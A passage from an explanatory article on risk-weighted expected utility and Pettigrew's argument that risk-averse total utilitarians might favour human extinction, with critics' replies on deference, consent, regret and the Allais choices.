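| F | Beom-seok | $0 | $5m | $0 |

E gives Afryea gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D. F gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, so both people prefer F. Yet for every ticket, E and F give the same two amounts and can differ only in who receives which. Total welfare is therefore the same under both.

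Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then risk-weights the totals, which makes E and F equally good. We could instead work out what each gamble is worth to each person, given that person's own attitude to risk, and then add up these values. This makes F better. Mogensen thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk requires the second method, because the reason for the Risk Principle was that we should not expose people to risks they would not take.

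But a consequentialist cannot choose in this way. The outcomes of E and F are equally good whichever ticket comes up, so someone who cares only about the goodness of outcomes must be indifferent between them. Someone who insists on F cares about something else, such as a person's authority over her own life, which people also defend when they object to paternalism. Pettigrew addresses his argument to total utilitarians, who can't accept the method that respect for others' attitudes seems to require.

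The method also fails for future people. What a gamble is worth to someone depends on how well off she would be in each outcome. Mogensen holds that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never exists, so the gamble has no defined value for her, and any sum that includes her is also undefined. This applies to nearly everyone who would live in Pettigrew's long futures, because extinction within the century would prevent their births.

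Mogensen considers three possible solutions. We could count only people who are certain to exist, which he finds reasonable, but then respect for attitudes to risk has little bearing on the long-run future. We could give people who never exist a welfare of zero, which he finds incredible. Or, for each possible population, we could add up what the gamble is worth to its members, assuming they will exist, and then risk-weight these sums.

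Mogensen credits Timothy Luke Williamson with an example that shows what is wrong with this last rule. It has three equally likely states, and everyone has a k of 2. A dash means the person never exists.

| Gamble | Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| G | Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| G | Csaba | 0 | 0 | – |
| H | Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| H | Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
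| H | Csaba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in that Csaba has a life worth living in state 3. Under G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10. The score is 6.67, which is 4 plus the remaining 6 weighted by (⅔)².

Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule treats them as one event with two equally likely results. Given that event, the gamble is worth 2.5 to Afryea, 2.5 to Beom-seok and 0.25 to Csaba, or 5.25 in total. The score is 4 plus 1.25 weighted by (⅔)², which is 4.56. Adding a good life without making anyone worse off has lowered the score, because the rule risk-weights Afryea's and Beom-seok's prospects separately and then risk-weights the result again. Pettigrew's method avoids this mistake and gives H a score of 6.78, but it disregards what Afryea and Beom-seok want in the choice between E and F.

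### Justifying the risk function instead of the choice

In a 2023 post, Pettigrew responds to the draft Mogensen released in December 2022. He continues to risk-weight total welfare, and argues that we mainly need to be able to justify our risk function to others, not the choice it leads to.

Pettigrew compares choosing a risk function for other people to choosing probabilities for them. Suppose Asa and Bea have the same evidence, but Asa thinks a share index is 50% likely to rise and Bea thinks it is 25% likely, and both views are rational. A utilitarian who must choose for them should aim for the most welfare, but utilitarianism doesn't specify which probabilities to use. She might use an average that she can justify to both, while still valuing only welfare. Pettigrew thinks that if rationality also permits many risk functions, she can choose one in the same way. If Asa and Bea complain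 that she chose an option neither wanted, she can answer that she was considering total welfare, while each of them was considering their own.

Mogensen gives two answers in the published article. First, if no permissible risk function is a better means to the good than any other, a consequentialist should conclude that none has priority, so a duty to use other people's risk functions must come from outside consequentialism. Second, if we do have such a duty out of respect, it should also stop us choosing E when Afryea and Beom-seok both want F. We could defend choosing E by telling them that it scores as high as any option under the risk function they share. But this defence takes no account of their particular attitudes, because E and F tie under every risk function.

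The first answer leaves Pettigrew free to add a duty of deference to utilitarianism, but utilitarianism gives him no reason to.

### Consent, and people whose existence depends on the choice

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk, even if those people already exist. On Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is her judgement about how to pursue her goals. If that judgement doesn't also reflect what is good for her, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to follow it when we make decisions that affect her interests, except perhaps when we act as her legal proxy or elected representative.

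Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbers' case differently. The leader should turn back because going on would expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor who doesn't know her patient's attitude to risk may still perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average, if he agrees to it. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient may well be risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't insist that there is a duty to avoid harming people without their consent. But if such a duty explains the climbers' case better than Pettigrew's principle does, he loses his main support for giving cautious people extra weight. Without that support, the extra weight looks arbitrary, because it makes a complaint that we took too much risk count for more than a complaint that we took too little.

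A duty of this kind would not clearly favour preventing extinction, since the people in a long miserable future would not have consented to it either. But total utilitarians don't recognise such a duty, so it can't repair an argument addressed to them.

Deference becomes harder still when our choice affects who will exist. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's case "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up risk-averse. Or you can wait until your stable thirties and have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. If you defer to the attitude of the child you have, you will conclude either way that you should have had the other, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's love of risk favours the gamble.

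We could try to avoid this by judging each option by the attitude of the child it would produce. In "City or Suburb?", a child has the same even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life in either place, but would be slightly better off in the suburb. A child raised there will be risk-averse, while one raised in the city will love risk. The gamble looks better by the city child's attitude than by the suburban child's, so under this rule you should move to the city, even though the child's life would be slightly worse there however the gamble turned out.

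Pettigrew partly anticipated this difficulty. He thinks we should at least avoid a risky option if we would avoid it for each possible population considered alone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles arise again if the populations are risk-averse to different degrees. Their cases seem less damaging to his comparison of charities than to a parent's choice, because a donation barely changes the probabilities of the four futures and so barely changes an average across their populations. The cases would matter much more to someone who could make extinction certain, since her choice would largely determine whose attitudes counted.

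### Why a utilitarian would defer at all

In a comment on Pettigrew's argument, Alejandro Ortega accepts that sufficiently risk-averse donors should favour extinction, but denies that everyone else should. He compares attitudes to risk with moral views. Suppose a utilitarian can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and a friend with different moral views tells her not to. If he doesn't persuade her, she has no reason to act on his values. Ortega thinks a risk-neutral utilitarian leading the climbers likewise has no intrinsic reason to follow their attitudes to risk. Their annoyance would count, but only as a loss of welfare, and she should otherwise go on.

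Pettigrew replied that the comparison fails because there may be a fact about which moral values are correct, whereas attitudes to risk are more like subjective preferences. He granted that a utilitarian could consistently deny any duty to defer. He thinks that view is mistaken, but said he did not know how to settle the matter. This is a significant concession, because the second conclusion was supposed to follow for longtermists who start from utilitarianism, and they can now consistently reject it.

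These objections to deference don't apply to the first conclusion, because a risk-averse donor who uses her own risk function isn't deferring to anyone. But the conflict with ex ante Pareto does apply, because she also risk-weights total welfare. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's practical objection, that trying to hasten extinction could make a miserable future more likely, applies too.

The second conclusion also cannot reinforce the first. The first argument assumes that a donor should use her own attitude to risk, and the second that she should use an average of other people's, so they cannot both be sound unless the two attitudes coincide. If Pettigrew is right about deference, a risk-averse donor must set aside her own risk aversion. If she then averages other people's risk functions as he suggests, she should give to the Happy Future Fund even if only a small share of those people are risk-neutral.

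## What the conclusion refutes, if anything

Anyone who accepts Pettigrew's reasoning but is sure that his conclusion is false must reject at least one of his premises. Philosophers call this a reductio ad absurdum: if a set of premises leads to an absurd conclusion, they can't all be true. A reductio doesn't show which premise is false, so people with different views can draw different lessons from the same argument. Besides the figures in his model, Pettigrew relies on four premises:

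- total utilitarianism is the right theory of value
- consequentialism is true
- a rational person may choose by REU and be as risk-averse as the argument requires
- she may be as risk-averse in moral choices as in choices for herself

### What each way out would cost

Longtermists who argue from expected utility already accept the first two premises. They will naturally reject one of the others, which leaves their own argument intact. Someone who rejects the theory of value or consequentialism also gives up a premise of the original case for longtermism.

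Suppose she gives up consequentialism because she believes we have a duty not to help end humanity, however good the results. She will refuse to fund the Quiet End Foundation. But this doesn't justify the longtermist's advice to give to the Happy Future Fund, because at k = 1.5 keeping the money still scores about 9 million utiles higher.

The easiest way to avoid Pettigrew's conclusion may be to accept all four premises and dispute one of his figures. A total utilitarian who thinks the mediocre future is a hundred times as valuable as he assumes can have any reasonable degree of risk aversion and still want to prevent extinction.

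Rejecting risk aversion would not protect consequentialists from every conclusion of this kind. Michael Da Silva argues that plausible consequentialist views can favour hastening extinction even without risk aversion, because large enough gains to the present generation could outweigh the loss of the future. On Pettigrew's figures, the future is worth about 10¹⁴ utiles in expectation, so each of ten billion people would have to gain about 10,000 years of extraordinary pleasure to outweigh its loss.

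A longtermist could also accept REU for personal choices and reject it for moral ones. One reason to do so is that a utilitarian who risk-weights total welfare can violate ex ante Pareto even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. However, the longtermist would have to explain why Sheila may refuse a gamble with her own welfare but must take the same gamble with other people's.

Expected utility might not rank the options either. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Hayden Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future that has no defined average. He compares it to the Pasadena game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads and the possible payoffs alternate between growing gains and growing losses. The probability-weighted sum of these payoffs depends on the order in which you add them. Wilkinson extends expected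 value theory to defend longtermism against this problem, but he also uses such cases to argue for risk aversion in moral choices. Pettigrew's model avoids the problem because it has only four outcomes, all of finite value.

### Ordinary judgments about risk

In a 2022 online discussion, the reader who asked Pettigrew about smaller probabilities of misery thought that the conclusion counts against REU itself. He argued that the main reason to adopt REU is that it fits the choices of ordinary risk-averse people. But he thought ordinary people would consider you insane if you asked them whether we should destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of a dystopian future, when the future is vastly more likely to be wonderful. If so, REU doesn't fit the choices that were supposed to support it.

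Pettigrew answered that expected utility theory is also unintuitive about the far future. He said most people would object to raising the probability of a billion-year future by 1 in 10¹⁴ instead of saving a million lives now. On his own figures, that increase is worth only 100,000 life-years, so expected utility theory also favours saving the lives. It would favour the increase if it were 1 in 100 billion, so his point still holds. He also suggested that people who recoil from ending the world may be rejecting total utilitarianism rather than REU.

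His critic replied that unintuitive verdicts count more against REU than against expected utility theory, because the latter has support besides intuitions about cases. He also argued that the theory of value can't explain people's reaction, because the case requires only that the worst futures are as bad as the best are good, which many people who aren't utilitarians believe. He found it hard to imagine anyone agreeing that a bad enough dystopia would justify ending the world, and then objecting that a billion years of suffering for all humanity isn't that bad.

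The critic, however, is inviting people to imagine a future that is almost certain to be wonderful, and REU doesn't recommend ending that world. If the only alternative to a wonderful future were a 1 in 10 million chance of misery, a donor would need a k of nearly 7 million to prefer extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future has a probability of only 1 in 100,000. If that probability were above about 1 in 37,000, a donor with a k of 1.5 would prefer letting humanity carry on over making extinction certain. Even at Buchak's limit for reasonable caution, a probability of about 1 in 350 would be enough.

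People would probably still refuse to end the world if they heard Pettigrew's actual figures. But on those figures, the mediocre future is by far the most likely result of carrying on, and people may well value it more than he does. Their refusal would then reflect a disagreement about value, so his second answer is stronger than the critic allowed.

### Diminishing value and regret

The critic also doubted that we need REU to explain caution. He suggested that if Sheila prefers 49 units of pleasure for certain to an even chance of 100, she doesn't really regard 100 as more than twice as good as 49. Pettigrew can stipulate that she does, but the critic questioned whether her preference would then make sense.

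Pettigrew replied that this explanation fails for the Allais choices, which no assignment of utilities can fit. The diminishing value of money can make someone cautious in both choices or bold in both, whereas most people are cautious only when they could have $1 million for certain. The philosophers Thoma and Weisberg find it plausible that $5 million is worth only twice as much as $1 million, but agree that this doesn't help expected utility theory explain most people's preferences.

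The Allais choices also make it harder for someone who adopts REU because she finds the Allais preferences reasonable to reject Pettigrew's level of risk aversion as unreasonable. His ranking of the charities reverses at a k of about 1.41, so a longtermist might set the limit of reasonable risk aversion there. But if $5 million is worth twice as much to a person as $1 million, she has both Allais preferences only if her k is above about 1.76. With a limit of 1.41, only people who value $5 million less than about 1.36 times as much as $1 million could have both preferences.

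Whether REU explains those preferences is disputed. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma (2019) finds technical and philosophical problems with both of Buchak's replies to an earlier critique.

Regret is a more promising rival. In the discussion with Pettigrew, Alejandro Ortega proposed that if Sheila gambles and sees no birds, she also suffers from knowing that she could have had 49. That makes her worst outcome worse than zero, so she maximises expected utility by taking the 49 if the regret would lower her utility by more than 2 utiles. Regret also fits the Allais choices, because losing after turning down a certain million feels much worse than losing a lottery you would probably have lost anyway. But if $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the regret must be more than nine times as bad as $1 million is good. Ortega suspected that he would lose the Allais preferences if he could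 forget his decision as soon as he made it, and he was weakly inclined to keep expected utility theory. Pettigrew agreed that a theory of regret could fit the preferences, and said that we should compare it with Buchak's in cases where the two recommend different choices.

The choice between charities is such a case, because the donor will be dead long before anyone knows whether the billion-year future is happy or miserable, so she has little to regret. Even if she did feel regret, a total utilitarian would count it as one person's loss of welfare, which is tiny compared with the billion utiles that the Happy Future Fund adds in expectation. So if regret explains all reasonable caution, the argument for extinction fails. But anyone who thinks Sheila may take the 49 even in the later version of her case, where she never learns the result, needs an explanation other than regret.

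### Pettigrew's earlier defence of expected utility

Pettigrew's own work gives some backing to the critic's claim that expected utility theory has other support. In 2015 he argued that when we assign a value to an option, we are estimating how good it will turn out to be, and that expected utilities are better estimates than Buchak's figures. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* illustrates his argument with a coin toss. You can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet. Either bet pays 100 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong, and declining pays 50. On expected utility theory, all three options are worth 50. For someone with a k of 2, each bet is worth 25 and declining is worth 50.

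If the coin lands heads, the bet on heads is worth 100 and the bet on tails is worth 0. The expected utilities are then wrong by 50 each, and the squares of these errors add up to 5,000. Buchak's figures are wrong by 75 and 25, and the squares add up to 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so the expected utilities have the smaller total squared error either way.

Buchak replies that decision theory should rank options and doesn't need to predict how good each will be. A risk-averse person cares more about errors concerning bad outcomes than about errors concerning good ones, so she has no reason to give all squared errors equal weight. Buchak concedes that we can then no longer see such a person as trying to estimate the value of her options accurately, in the ordinary sense of accuracy. The critic can use the squared-error argument to defend expected utility without relying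 on intuitions about gambles, but only if he can show that valuing an option means estimating its result.

In the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew fits Buchak's preferences into expected utility theory by assigning a utility to each outcome together with the act that led to it. Winning £50 in a gamble can then have a different utility from receiving £50 for certain. He calculates the new utility by multiplying the old one by the outcome's weight in REU and dividing by its probability. The table uses one of Buchak's examples, with k = 2.

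| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Weight in REU | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 0.33 | 5.5 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

The new utilities have an ordinary expected value of 4.14, exactly the REU of the original gamble.

Buchak objects that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognisable in the person's preferences. The best outcome now has the lowest utility. And if we subtract 3 from all the original utilities, which changes no preference between gambles, the new utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the best outcome then has a higher utility than the worst. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends finer descriptions of outcomes, thinks utility should cover everything a person ultimately cares about. He accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility theory.

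Even if Pettigrew's method works, it can't help the longtermist avoid his conclusion, because it preserves every preference, including the one for the Quiet End Foundation. At k = 1.5, the method would remove almost all of the long happy future's utility. A total utilitarian can't accept that, because this future contains the same welfare however unlikely it was. In defence of his method, Pettigrew cites Bernard Williams's view that someone may reasonably think a death worse if she causes it herself. Williams used this view against utilitarianism. A reader who prefers Pettigrew's earlier position can therefore reject his argument for extinction only by insisting that welfare alone determines utility, as total utilitarians do.

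### Extinction on one planet or two

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which REU has strange implications even for someone who thinks extinction is the safer choice. There are two planets, ours and a neighbour, with a 30% chance that both civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With R(x) = x², one planet's future is worth −2, so extinction is slightly better.

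We can go extinct now, or wait to see whether we develop a technology that would let us prevent civilisation on the other planet too. The technology has a 50% chance of working. If it fails, we end only our own civilisation.

| Result | Extinct now: probability | Extinct now: weight | Wait: probability | Wait: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other planet a utopia | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Both planets extinct | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
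| Other planet a dystopia | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.2775 |
| REU | | −2 | | −15.5 |

Going extinct now therefore scores higher than waiting, even though waiting might let us prevent, on the other planet, the same gamble we refuse on our own. Waiting halves the probabilities of utopia and dystopia, but it removes three-quarters of the weight on utopia and less than half of the weight on dystopia. An even chance of a gamble worth −2 or a certain 0 thus scores far below either. Under expected utility theory, it would always score between the two.

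Buchak's account of choices over time offers a partial defence. A person could wait and resolve never to use the technology, which also scores −2. But if it worked, using it would raise her score from −2 to 0, so she would have to stick to a plan she no longer preferred. If she expects to abandon the plan, then under REU she should choose extinction before she can find out whether the technology works.

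Decision theorists already knew that refusing free information can be rational under REU. Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that information may mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think their case is harder to explain away, because gaining a new ability carries no such risk. They leave open whether the case is a strong reason to abandon REU. Work on the theory continues in Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), which adapts Buchak's approach.

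Pettigrew doesn't choose among the premises either. Of the overall conclusion he writes in the Monist article, "I confess, I don't know."
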